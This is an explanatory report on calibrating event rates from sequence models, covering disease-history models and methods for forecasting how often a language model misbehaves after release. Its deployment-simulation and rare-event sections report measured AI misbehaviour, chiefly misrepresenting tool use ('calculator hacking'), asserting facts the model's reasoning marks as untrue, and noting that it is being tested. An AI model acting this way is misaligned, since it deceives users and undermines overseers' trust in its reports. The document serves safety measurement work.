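# Checking Predicted Event Rates from Sequence Models Against Observed Incidence Across Several Orders of Magnitude

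## What a predicted event rate is and what calibration means for it

A sequence model is a statistical model that predicts the next item in an ordered series from the items before it, and sometimes also predicts when that item will arrive. The best-known examples are language models, which continue a text one word fragment at a time. Researchers also use sequence models to forecast how often something will happen, such as how many people in their sixties will develop a given disease within a year, or how many in every 100,000 of a chatbot's replies will misstate what a software tool returned. These forecasts are predicted event rates. Checking one means counting how often the event later happened and comparing the two numbers. This is difficult because a single model's rates can range from one in a million to one in ten, and errors in the lowest rates barely affect most ordinary measures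 of accuracy.

This report uses two examples throughout. The first is Delphi-2M, a model of disease histories. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on the records of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and treated each person's diagnoses as a sequence of dated items (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). Given a person's history so far, the model produces a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death.

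The other case, deployment simulation, is a method for forecasting how often a language model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, kept the part of each up to and including a user's message (the prefix), and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader, here another language model, labelled each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast rate for each kind was the share of replies given that label.

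### Events, exposure and rates

An event is whatever the analyst decides to count. For Delphi-2M, it is the first record of a diagnosis, so a person can have each event only once. For deployment simulation, it is a reply that the grader labels as a given kind of misbehaviour. In both cases the analyst counts records, which can differ from what happened because a disease may begin years before a doctor records it and a grader can mislabel a reply.

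Exposure is the amount of opportunity the event had to occur. For chatbot replies, it is the number of replies. For people, it is person-time, the sum of the periods during which each person could have had the event and the researchers would have known about it. *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects* (Rothman, 2002), an epidemiology textbook chapter, gives the example of five people followed for death from leukaemia. Suppose the study lasts ten years. One person dies of leukaemia after six years, another dies in a car crash after four, a third moves away after two and loses contact with the researchers, and the other two stay to the end. The exposure is 6 + 4 + 2 + 10 + 10 = 32 person-years. With one event, the rate is 1/32, or about 0.03 per person-year. Dividing by five people instead would treat the person who moved away as known not to have died of leukaemia during the full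 ten years.

An event rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, and the number is meaningless without its unit. In an example from Rothman, 47 cases in 158 person-months is 0.30 cases per person-month, which is the same rate as 3.57 cases per person-year. A rate can be above 1 because it is not a share of the population. Delphi-2M's rates are per day and most health statistics are per year, so forgetting to convert puts every prediction off by a factor of 365.

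A predicted event rate is checked against observed incidence, which is the number of events counted over a stated period, divided by exposure. Williams and colleagues call their version of this quantity "prevalence", meaning the share of replies that contain the misbehaviour. Epidemiologists use that word for the share of people who have a disease at a given moment, however long ago it began, which cannot be compared with a predicted event rate.

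### From a rate to a probability

Most people who ask about a disease want a probability over some period, which epidemiologists call a risk. A risk cannot be interpreted unless the period is stated. Rothman gives the example of a newspaper report that 60-year-old women have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. That figure would be far too high for the next month and too low for the rest of their lives.

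If the rate λ stays constant over a time t, the conversion takes three steps. Cut t into n short pieces. In each piece the chance of an event is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all n pieces without one is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces shrink, that product approaches exp(−λt), and the probability of at least one event is whatever remains:

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

Shmatko and colleagues use this formula with t = 365.25 days to turn Delphi-2M's daily rates into yearly probabilities. A daily rate of one in a million gives a yearly probability of 0.0365%, about the same as multiplying the rate by 365.25. A daily rate of one in a thousand gives 30.6%, where multiplication would give 36.5%.

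| Rate × time | Probability of at least one event | Excess of the simple product over the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | less than 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0952 | 5% |
| 0.22 | 0.197 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.632 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.865 | 131% |

The row for 0.22 is a worked example from Rothman, in which 1,000 people have a death rate of 11 per 1,000 person-years for 20 years. Multiplying the rate by the time predicts 220 deaths, but the expected number is about 197, because each death leaves fewer people at risk of dying later. His rule of thumb is that multiplication works well when the resulting risk is below about 20%. For the rare events that make up most of the range, an analyst can therefore treat a yearly rate and a yearly probability as the same number. At the top of the range, treating them as the same would make an accurate model appear wrong.

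The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that nothing else, such as death from another cause, prevents the event first. Disease rates climb with age, so over long periods the analyst splits the time into intervals short enough for a constant rate to be reasonable, then multiplies together the probabilities of avoiding the event in each interval. Someone who dies of a stroke at 62 cannot develop dementia at 75, so a 20-year dementia probability from this formula exceeds the share of people who will get the diagnosis. Over a single year the discrepancy is usually small.

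For chatbot replies, the rate per reply is already a probability, and the formula instead gives the probability of at least one event over many replies. At 10 events per 100,000 replies, a user who receives 1,000 replies has about a 9.5% chance of encountering at least one event, and a user who receives 10,000 has about a 63% chance. This assumes that replies are independent, which is doubtful for a single user who keeps asking about the same things.

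### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between predicted rates and observed frequencies. A model that predicts 20 cases per 100,000 person-years for a large group of people is calibrated for that group if about that many occur. Discrimination is the ability to rank higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones, regardless of the absolute rates, and a model can have either property without the other.

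Three models predict event rates for three groups of 100,000 people over one year. Model A predicts each group's rate correctly. Model B multiplies each of model A's rates by ten. Model C gives everyone the overall average rate.

| Group | Cases observed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Middle risk | 20 | 20 | 200 | 74 |
| High risk | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 74 |
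| Total | 222 | 222 | 2,220 | 222 |

Models A and B rank the groups in the same order, so any measure that depends only on ranking scores them equally. The most common such measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the event received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. But a health service that used model B to plan beds would provide ten times too many. Model C would give the right number of beds but would not help decide whom to examine.

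This matters when reading published results, which often emphasize discrimination. Shmatko and colleagues report that Delphi-2M's AUC for the next diagnosis averages about 0.76 on UK Biobank participants held out of training. They separately checked calibration by comparing predicted rates with observed cases in five-year age brackets, and report a close match. When they applied the model unchanged to registry data on 1.93 million Danes, the average AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 in the comparable British test. The small drop suggests that the model ranks Danes almost as well as Britons, but it isn't evidence of calibration, because it would have been just as small if every disease were half as common in Denmark as the model predicted.

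Which property a user needs depends on the decision. A clinic with 500 screening appointments to give out needs only the ranking. The official who decides how many appointments to fund needs the rates, as does a developer who wants to know before release whether a model will produce a thousand or ten thousand harmful replies a day.

### Orders of magnitude and the logarithmic scale

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, that differ by a factor of up to about 150, or a little over two orders of magnitude. The lowest rate was 2.2 per 100,000 replies, for remarking in its reasoning that it is in a test, and the highest was 322.3 per 100,000, for presenting information as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. Shmatko and colleagues grouped Delphi-2M's predicted incidences from one in a million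 up to 1, a range of six orders of magnitude.

On a linear axis one metre long that runs from 0 to 322.3, the rate of 2.2 would sit 7 millimetres from zero and be hard to tell apart by eye from a forecast of 1 or 4. A logarithmic scale gives equal distance to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If the metre runs from 1 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, 2.2 sits at 11 centimetres and 322.3 at 84, and an error of a factor of two covers 10 centimetres wherever it occurs. Zero has no place on this scale, so the observed rate of an event that never occurs in the sample can't be plotted.

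Ratios are easier to read than absolute gaps, and they also better reflect the consequences of an error. Suppose a forecast puts some misbehaviour at 1 per 100,000 replies and the true rate is 10 per 100,000. The error is only 0.009 percentage points, which looks negligible, but over a billion replies it is the difference between 10,000 events and 100,000. Expected calibration error, a common summary for classifiers, averages absolute gaps, so this error would barely change it. Williams and colleagues use a ratio for the same reason. They care less about absolute error in a frequency than about large multiplicative errors that change how much harm to expect. They divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller, so that twice too high and twice too low both score 2. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the work, gives the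 example of a true rate of 10 per 100,000, for which an error of 1.5 means an estimate of either 15 or 6.67 per 100,000.

Which of two forecasts looks worse can depend on whether error is measured as a difference or a ratio. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 35.2. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127.2 and the observed rate was 322.3. The fabricated facts forecast had the larger absolute error (195 per 100,000, against 34), but the calculator hacking forecast was off by a larger factor (21, against 2.5).

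Over a range this wide, ratios are better than differences for judging whether a forecast got the scale of a problem right, but they don't suit every purpose. Someone hiring reviewers for the bad replies should look at the gap of 195, because each of those replies takes time to review. Ratios also give a rare and trivial misbehaviour the same weight as a common and serious one, and at very low counts one or two chance events can change them greatly.

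### Total, category and individual

"Are the predicted rates right?" covers three separate questions, and a model can pass on one and fail on another.

The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 add up to about 1,222 labelled events per 100,000 replies, counting a reply with two labels twice. The observed total is about 1,444, or 1.18 times as many. A fairly close total doesn't show that the individual forecasts are accurate, because four common categories supply more than 70% of the observed total and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A perfect forecast for calculator hacking would have lowered the ratio only from 1.18 to 1.15.

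Calibration can be checked by category, comparing predicted and observed rates separately for each disease or each kind of misbehaviour. The error of 21 is visible at this level. Most of the evidence on deployment simulation is also at this level. The method predicts one rate per category and makes no separate forecast for each reply, so its results can't be checked in any finer detail.

Delphi-2M predicts different rates of the same disease for different people, and those rates could be wrong even where the disease's overall rate is correct, as with model C above. Nobody can check this on one person, who either gets the disease or does not, so the analyst has to pool people with similar predictions and compare each pool's average prediction with its incidence. Even if they match perfectly, individual outcomes remain hard to predict, because a person with a correct predicted risk of 3% will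 usually stay free of the disease. When Shmatko and colleagues simulated people's futures from age 60, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 matched the observed ones well across the population, but only about 17% of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13% using age and sex alone.

The order of work follows from these definitions. The analyst first obtains a rate from the model, using special methods if the event is too rare to appear in ordinary sampling, and then counts events and exposure under the definition the prediction used. The analyst next compares a single rate with a single count, allowing for chance, then many rates together on a logarithmic scale, and then the model's forecasts with a simple alternative, such as assuming that last year's rates will hold. If the predictions are consistently high or low, it helps to find the cause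 before adjusting anything, because a correction that suits one cause can make matters worse under another. The last step is to ask how far a good result applies to people or a model not included in the check.

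## Getting a predicted rate from a sequence model

Few sequence models produce an event rate directly. A language model outputs probabilities for the next word fragment, which don't directly show how often its replies will misstate a tool result. Researchers get rates by building a model that outputs them, by sampling many possible futures from a model and counting those that contain the event, or by having a language model write new replies to real conversations and counting the bad ones.

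Each route estimates the rate the model implies, which may differ from the rate at which the event will happen. When the analyst compares this estimate with real events, noise or bias from the extraction can therefore look like a fault in the model.

### Reading the rate from the output

Delphi-2M is a modified version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its input tokens represent diagnoses and other facts about a person instead of word fragments, and each is paired with the person's age in days. Shmatko and colleagues replaced GPT-2's encoding of a token's position in the text with an encoding of age, and they prevented the model from using one token to predict another recorded at the same time. They also trained it to predict waiting times, which makes its outputs usable as rates. The model uses sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use as inputs but does not predict them. It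 has 2.2 million parameters, which is very small for a transformer.

For each possible next event i, the network outputs a logit, a number that can take any positive or negative value. Delphi-2M's logits are the logarithms of daily rates:

λᵢ = exp(logitᵢ)

This comes from a model of competing waiting times. Suppose every disease has its own random waiting time, each with the exponential distribution that a constant rate produces, and the disease with the shortest wait becomes the person's next diagnosis. Let Λ be the sum of all the rates. The wait until the next event of any kind then has an exponential distribution with rate Λ, and the probability that the next event is disease j is

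P(j) = λⱼ / Λ = exp(logitⱼ) / Σ exp(logitᵢ)

The right-hand side is the softmax function, which language models already use to turn logits into probabilities. One set of logits therefore predicts both which event comes next and when.

Training reduces the sum of two losses. If the next event in a record is j, after a wait of T days, the losses are

next-event loss = −log(λⱼ / Λ)

waiting-time loss = −log Λ + ΛT

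The next-event loss, which is used to train ordinary language models, cannot determine the absolute size of the rates. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies Λ and every λ by exp(c), so the factor cancels and the next-event loss stays the same. The waiting-time loss, however, changes to −log Λ − c + exp(c)ΛT. The table shows this for an invented model with two diseases and c = log 10 (about 2.3).

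| | Original logits | Log 10 added to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of disease A, per day | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Rate of disease B, per day | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Probability that A comes next | 25% | 25% |
| Next-event loss if A comes next | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Average wait for the next event | 2,500 days | 250 days |
| Waiting-time loss after a wait of 2,500 days | 8.82 | 15.52 |

A model trained only on the order of diagnoses could produce either column, so its rates would be meaningless even if it predicted the next diagnosis perfectly.

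Over the N intervals in the training records, the total waiting-time loss is lowest when exp(c) = N / ΣΛT, the ratio of observed events to the number the model expected, ΣΛT. If the model expected half as many events as the records contain, doubling every rate would reduce the loss. When the two losses are added, their sum is −log λⱼ + ΛT, so the best constant shift to a single disease's logit makes its expected cases equal its observed cases. Training therefore pushes the model towards the right totals in the training data, but this doesn't guarantee the right totals for other people or for particular groups within the data.

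The exponential of a logit is a daily rate, and a constant daily rate r gives a yearly risk of 1 − exp(−365.25r). A logit of −12 gives a daily rate of 0.00000614, which adds up to 0.00224 over a year. The yearly risk is therefore 0.224%, or about 224 cases per 100,000 people. A logit of −11 gives 0.61%. Yearly risks from one in a million to one in ten correspond to logits from about −19.7 to −8.2, so five orders of magnitude in risk span fewer than 12 units of the network's output.

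### Constant rates and "no event" tokens

The formulas assume that each rate stays constant until the next event, which is unrealistic for a healthy young adult who may go twenty years without a diagnosis. Shmatko and colleagues shortened such gaps by adding "no event" tokens to every record. They drew 20 random dates from a span of 100 years, an average of one every five years, and kept those within the period covered by the person's data. Each token lets the model update its rates for the person's new age, and an analyst can insert another one to get a prediction at any age.

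Some error remains. If a disease's rate doubles every ten years, the best single rate for a five-year gap is about 20% too high at the start and 15% too low at the end.

Leaving the no-event tokens out of the losses would make every rate too high. An interval that ends in one is person-time in which no disease was recorded, so dropping it would remove exposure without removing any cases. In their methods section, Shmatko and colleagues include these tokens in both losses. They write in the main text that padding tokens do not enter the likelihood, but they presumably mean the blank tokens that fill out short records. The no-event tokens also provide a quick check on the scale of the predicted rates. Since they occur about once every five years by design, the model should give them a rate of about 0.00055 per day, which is a logit of −7.5.

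Reading rates this way takes little compute, because a single pass through the network gives every rate. But each is the rate at which that event comes next, given the history so far. In one participant's record, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. A one-year risk of death calculated just before that diagnosis assumes the earlier, much lower rate for the whole year, so it leaves out deaths that follow a new diagnosis within the year, and longer forecasts leave out more of them.

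An earlier model, *MOTOR* (Steinberg, Fries and colleagues, 2023), avoids both the single constant rate and this omission. It is a transformer trained on up to 55 million patient records to predict the time until each of 8,192 kinds of event, regardless of what else happens in between. From any point in a person's history, MOTOR divides the future into pieces and gives each piece its own constant rate. The probability that the event doesn't happen in any of the pieces is exp(−Σλₚtₚ), where λₚ is the rate in piece p and tₚ is the time spent in it. With a rate of 2 per 1,000 person-years for five years and 4 per 1,000 for the next five, the ten-year risk is 1 − exp(−0.03), or 2.96%. Holding the first rate for all ten years would give 1.98%.

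MOTOR's training also accounts for event-free time directly. A piece observed for a time U contributes λ exp(−λU) to the likelihood if the event occurred in it, and exp(−λU) if it did not. A record that stops early still counts for the time it covers, on the assumption that records do not end for reasons related to the person's risk. However, MOTOR predicts only a fixed list of events. Predicting a new event requires fitting additional parameters to examples of it. The model also does not generate whole futures in which combinations of events could be counted.

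### Counting simulated futures

Many medical sequence models have no output for rates. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models trained on the records of 118 million patients. Comet predicts only the next token, but some tokens represent intervals of time, such as three to six months. To estimate a patient's risk, the researchers give Comet the patient's history and sample a next token from its predicted probabilities. They add that token to the history and repeat, usually for up to 2,000 tokens. A time token moves the clock forward by the geometric midpoint of its interval, so "three to six months" counts as about 4.2 months. The researchers generate n futures this way and estimate the risk as the fraction that contain the event before the deadline. This method, which approximates a probability with repeated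 random draws, is called Monte Carlo estimation.

The draws have to follow the model's probabilities exactly. Chatbots often use settings that favour likely tokens, which makes text more predictable but would cause rare diseases to be drawn too seldom. Waxler and colleagues therefore sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Some futures run out of tokens before they reach the deadline. Waxler and colleagues keep such a future if the event has already occurred in it and discard it otherwise. Suppose 5 of 100 futures contain the event, 75 reach the deadline without it and 20 run out of tokens without it. Their formula gives 5/80, or 6.25%. If none of the 20 discarded futures would have contained the event by the deadline, the correct rate is 5%. The estimate is too high whenever the discarded futures would have had a lower share of events than the ones kept.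 It could also be too low, since the sickest patients generate the most tokens and the discarded futures might therefore have had a higher share. For predictions of new diseases over two years, the researchers retried unfinished futures up to twice, which reduces the problem.

One set of simulated futures can provide almost any estimate for the period, such as a patient's risk of a stroke, the number of emergency visits, or the chance that one diagnosis comes before another. The simulated futures also include events that follow from other new events, which a single rate read from Delphi-2M leaves out.

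### The resolution of a count

With 100 futures per person, the only possible estimates are 0, 1%, 2% and so on, but most diseases have yearly risks between 0 and 1%. If a person's true risk under the model is 0.1%, the estimate will be zero about 90% of the time and 1% or more the rest of the time.

This makes it hard even to rank people. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, calculated the effect for an outcome that affects 1 in 10,000 people. With 100 futures per person, someone with ten times the average risk gets a higher estimate than someone at average risk only 9.4% of the time. In nearly all other cases, both estimates are zero.

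Sampling error can also make an accurate model look badly calibrated. Suppose everyone has a true risk of 0.1% and the model's probabilities are perfect. With 100 sampled futures per person, about 90.5% of people get an estimate of 0, 9.1% get 1%, and a few get more. If an analyst groups people by estimate and follows them up, each group will have an incidence of about 0.1%. The first group will have events despite an estimate of 0, and the second will have about a tenth of the events estimated.

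Averages over many people don't have this problem. Simulating 100 futures for each of 10,000 people gives a million futures, so the average can vary in steps of one in a million. A risk of 0.1% then produces about 1,000 events, with a sampling error of about 3%. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of events, so an error of 10% requires about 100 events. That takes 10,000 futures for a risk of 1%, 100,000 for a risk of 0.1% and 100 million for a risk of one in a million. For common diseases in a large population, one future per person can be enough. Shmatko and colleagues simulated one for each of about 63,600 people when they compared disease rates at ages 70 to 75.

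Waxler and colleagues used between 20 and 80 futures per patient, depending on the task. For six new diseases over two years they used 60, so their smallest nonzero estimate was 1.7%, while each disease occurred in fewer than 1.5% of the patients. Their results on these tasks were particularly sensitive to the number of futures. Across the tasks they tested, gains from adding more futures began to level off at around 64, to differing degrees. They also generated 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients. The share of patients with each diagnosis, drug, test or procedure in these futures agreed strongly with the patients' real records. This is evidence about population averages, which half a million futures can estimate much more finely than 25 futures can estimate one patient's risk.

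Computing time grows in proportion to the number of futures generated. Solo and colleagues estimated that one published set of hospital predictions, which needed about 4.3 million futures, would take more than 1,500 hours of A100 processor time with the original code. They cut this about ninefold through better engineering, but a hospital still could not easily generate thousands of futures for every patient each time it updated a risk.

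### Getting more from each future

At every step, the model calculates a probability that the next token will be the event. Counting wastes this information because it records only whether the event was drawn. Solo and colleagues developed two estimators that use the probabilities instead.

SCOPE adds up the event's probability at each step of an ordinary simulated future, stopping when the event occurs or the period ends. Suppose a future has four steps, with probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the event does not occur. Counting gives 0 and SCOPE gives 0.001. SCOPE is unbiased, meaning that its average over many futures equals the model's true probability. This is because at each step, drawing an event with probability p adds p to the count on average, which is the amount SCOPE adds.

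REACH prevents the event from occurring. At each step it sets the event's probability to zero, rescales the others and keeps a note of the original probability. The estimate is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The product is the chance that the event doesn't occur at any step, as in the calculation for a rate that changes over time. For the same four steps, REACH gives 0.0009997.

The difference between the two estimators is larger for common events. Solo and colleagues give an example equivalent to tossing a coin until it lands heads, up to three times. The probability of getting heads at some point is 7/8. SCOPE gives 0.5 if the first toss is heads, 1 if the second is, and 1.5 if there is a third toss. Over many runs, these average 7/8, but 1.5 is not a possible probability, and capping it at 1 would bias the average. REACH gives 7/8 every time. Solo and colleagues prove that, for any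 model and any event, REACH never varies more than counting or SCOPE does. SCOPE can vary more than counting, even for some rare events.

SCOPE can reuse one set of futures for any number of events with almost no extra computation. REACH has to generate new text for each future in which the event occurred, because it completes those futures again without the event. For an event with a probability of 1%, that is about one future in a hundred. Solo and colleagues suggest SCOPE for long lists of outcomes and REACH for a few important ones.

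They tested both on hospital records, using 11 outcomes in the public MIMIC-IV database and 10 of those outcomes in records from the University of Chicago. For each method they measured how many tokens it needed to stay within 0.01 of the AUC that counting achieved with 100 futures. The median saving in tokens was between 2.5-fold and 3.4-fold. The saving was more than 80-fold for two rare outcomes in MIMIC-IV, very high blood sodium and very low blood potassium. There was no saving for admission to intensive care in MIMIC-IV, probably because earlier entries in the record usually signal the admission, so there are few unexpected admissions for which the probabilities would help.

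The AUC measures ranking, so these figures don't directly show how much computing accurate rates require. Solo and colleagues report, though, that calibration was about as good as with counting. SCOPE and REACH remove only sampling noise, so if the model's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, the estimates will be too, however precise they are.

Both estimators also require the event to be a single token. In Comet, a diagnosis takes one to three tokens, and Waxler and colleagues define some outcomes by both a diagnosis and the type of hospital visit. To use SCOPE or REACH for such outcomes, researchers would first have to add a token that marks the outcome whenever its conditions are met.

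### Regenerating replies to real conversations

Misbehaviour by a chatbot has no token of its own. Whether a reply misstates a tool's output depends on the whole reply and on what the tool returned, so someone or something has to read it. Deployment simulation therefore counts labelled replies. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample prefixes. The researchers choose user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and each chosen message marks the end of a prefix. Sampling messages gives long conversations more weight, which suits a rate per reply.
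2. Regenerate the next reply. The unreleased model answers each prefix in a setting made as similar as possible to the live product.
3. Audit the replies. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Estimate frequencies. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list and fix the grader's instructions for each one. They then work out each kind's share of the replies, with a small adjustment that keeps a count of zero from becoming a forecast of zero.
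5. Recheck after release. The same graders label real replies from the new model. The researchers then check whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

The adjustment in the fourth step is (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of labelled replies and N is the total number of replies. With no labelled replies in 200,000, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000.

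The audit in the third step lets the method find new problems as well as measure known ones. Williams and colleagues report that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, though they ran that test after release and it covered only one, fairly common behaviour. An audit can miss rare behaviour. For their audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed the search would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for chance and for up to ten new kinds, they calculated they could expect to detect those with a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average.

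The method simulates only one reply per conversation. For the GPT-5.4 forecast, GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in each prefix. In real use, GPT-5.4 would have written those replies too, and the user might have responded differently. A problem that builds up over many exchanges with the new model could therefore occur more or less often than predicted. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. This supports simulating a single reply for the chats they studied, but it is weaker evidence that one reply is enough for long tasks in which each action changes what the model can do next.

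Tools are a harder problem because a coding assistant may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and an unreleased model could cause real damage by doing these things on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. They then had a third model pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, limited to those where the full state of the code was available.

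The main forecasts covered only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), API traffic, and conversations with attached files, which their system could not process. The exposure is therefore replies within this filtered traffic, and a forecast of 10 per 100,000 cannot be applied to companies using the model through the API. The recheck after release has the same exclusions, so even a perfect match would leave the rates elsewhere unknown.

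Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample its private conversations, but they can follow the same steps with prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These chats are older and resemble current traffic less closely.

### Matching the route to the rate

| Route | Lowest practical rate | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading rates from the output | No limit from sampling | Rates stay constant until the next event | One pass per history |
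| Counting futures for one person | About 1 in 100 with 100 futures, and then only roughly | Simulated futures follow a realistic course | Up to thousands of tokens per future |
| Counting futures for a population | About 1 in 10,000 with a million futures, within 10% | As above | As above, for every person |
| SCOPE or REACH | Well below 1 in 100 for one person | As above, and the event is a single token | Fewer futures for most rare events |
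| Regenerating replies | A few per 100,000 with 200,000 replies | Old prefixes resemble future traffic | One reply per prefix, plus grading |

For individual risks below 1%, an analyst should use the model's own rate if it outputs one, and SCOPE or REACH otherwise. Simple counting is adequate for common events and for averages over large groups. It is also the easiest method for combinations of events, which may have no single rate or token.

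Very low rates read from the output may be unreliable even though sampling doesn't limit how low they can go. If the 402,799 people in Delphi-2M's training data had each contributed about 65 years of records, a disease with a yearly rate of one in a million would have appeared about 26 times. The model can output a rate ten times lower for some of those people, but it would have had almost no cases to learn that rate from.

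For chatbot replies, the sample size limits how low a rate can be estimated by simulation. A simulation of 200,000 replies would contain about 100 cases of a misbehaviour that occurs in 50 per 100,000 replies. If the rate were 1 per 100,000, the simulation would contain only about two cases on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Estimating a rate that low requires either deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for that choice, or extrapolating from less rare events.

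## Estimating rates of events too rare to sample directly

A misbehaviour that occurs in one in ten million replies would almost certainly not appear in a simulation of 200,000. A count of zero puts an upper limit on the rate, but it is consistent with both one in ten million and one in a billion.

Researchers can estimate the rate of an event too rare to sample directly by measuring how close the model comes to producing it and extrapolating. They can also make the event more common in a known way and correct for the change, or split it into a series of less rare steps. All these methods rely on assumptions in place of missing observations, so researchers should first test them on events common enough to count.

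### Elicitation probability

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same query can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's "elicitation probability" as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. Even when a sampled reply doesn't show the behaviour, this probability measures how close the query came to causing it.

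Many queries that look safe have a small but nonzero probability of eliciting a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

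The event rate per reply is the average elicitation probability across queries. Jones and colleagues forecast three related quantities. To see how they differ, suppose 10 of 10,000 queries have an elicitation probability of 1% and the other 9,990 have a probability of one in a million.

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries, which here is 1%.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1%, it is 10 in 10,000. With a threshold of 50%, it is zero.
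- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one event if each query gets one reply. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, or about 10.5% here.

The event rate in this example is 1.1 per 100,000 replies. Behaviour frequency, which is easily confused with event rate, is the share of queries that are risky. A behaviour frequency of 0.1% means that one query in a thousand is risky, but most replies to those queries may still be harmless. Aggregate risk can be converted to an event rate. When the individual probabilities are small, the rate is about −log(1 − aggregate risk) divided by the number of queries.

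### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The riskiest of 100,000 queries will probably be riskier than any in an evaluation of 1,000, just as the tallest of 100,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of 1,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how much riskier. They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million and 0.37 for a probability of one half.

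Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, which statisticians call the survival function. The method assumes that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They don't state what survival they assign to each score, but in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) infer from one of Jones and colleagues' graphs that the i-th highest of m scores gets i/(m + 1). This means that in a set of 1,000, about one query in a thousand is expected to exceed the top score.

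Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Its survival is 1/n by definition, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since log(1/n) = −log n, solving for the score gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print log n − b in place of log n + b, which appears to be a sign slip. Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula as derived here.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 0.0001. The line through these points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

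| Number of queries | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability of the top query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

Each tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p by a third. With the printed sign, the formula would instead give a probability above 99% at 10,000 queries. The example also shows why the score takes a logarithm twice. The probability rose a hundredfold between the two measured points, and extending a straight line on an ordinary logarithmic scale would give 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

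The same line gives the other two forecasts. For behaviour frequency, the analyst finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.017 gives a frequency of one in 100,000. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, most from the evaluation results and those in the top 1/m from the fitted line.

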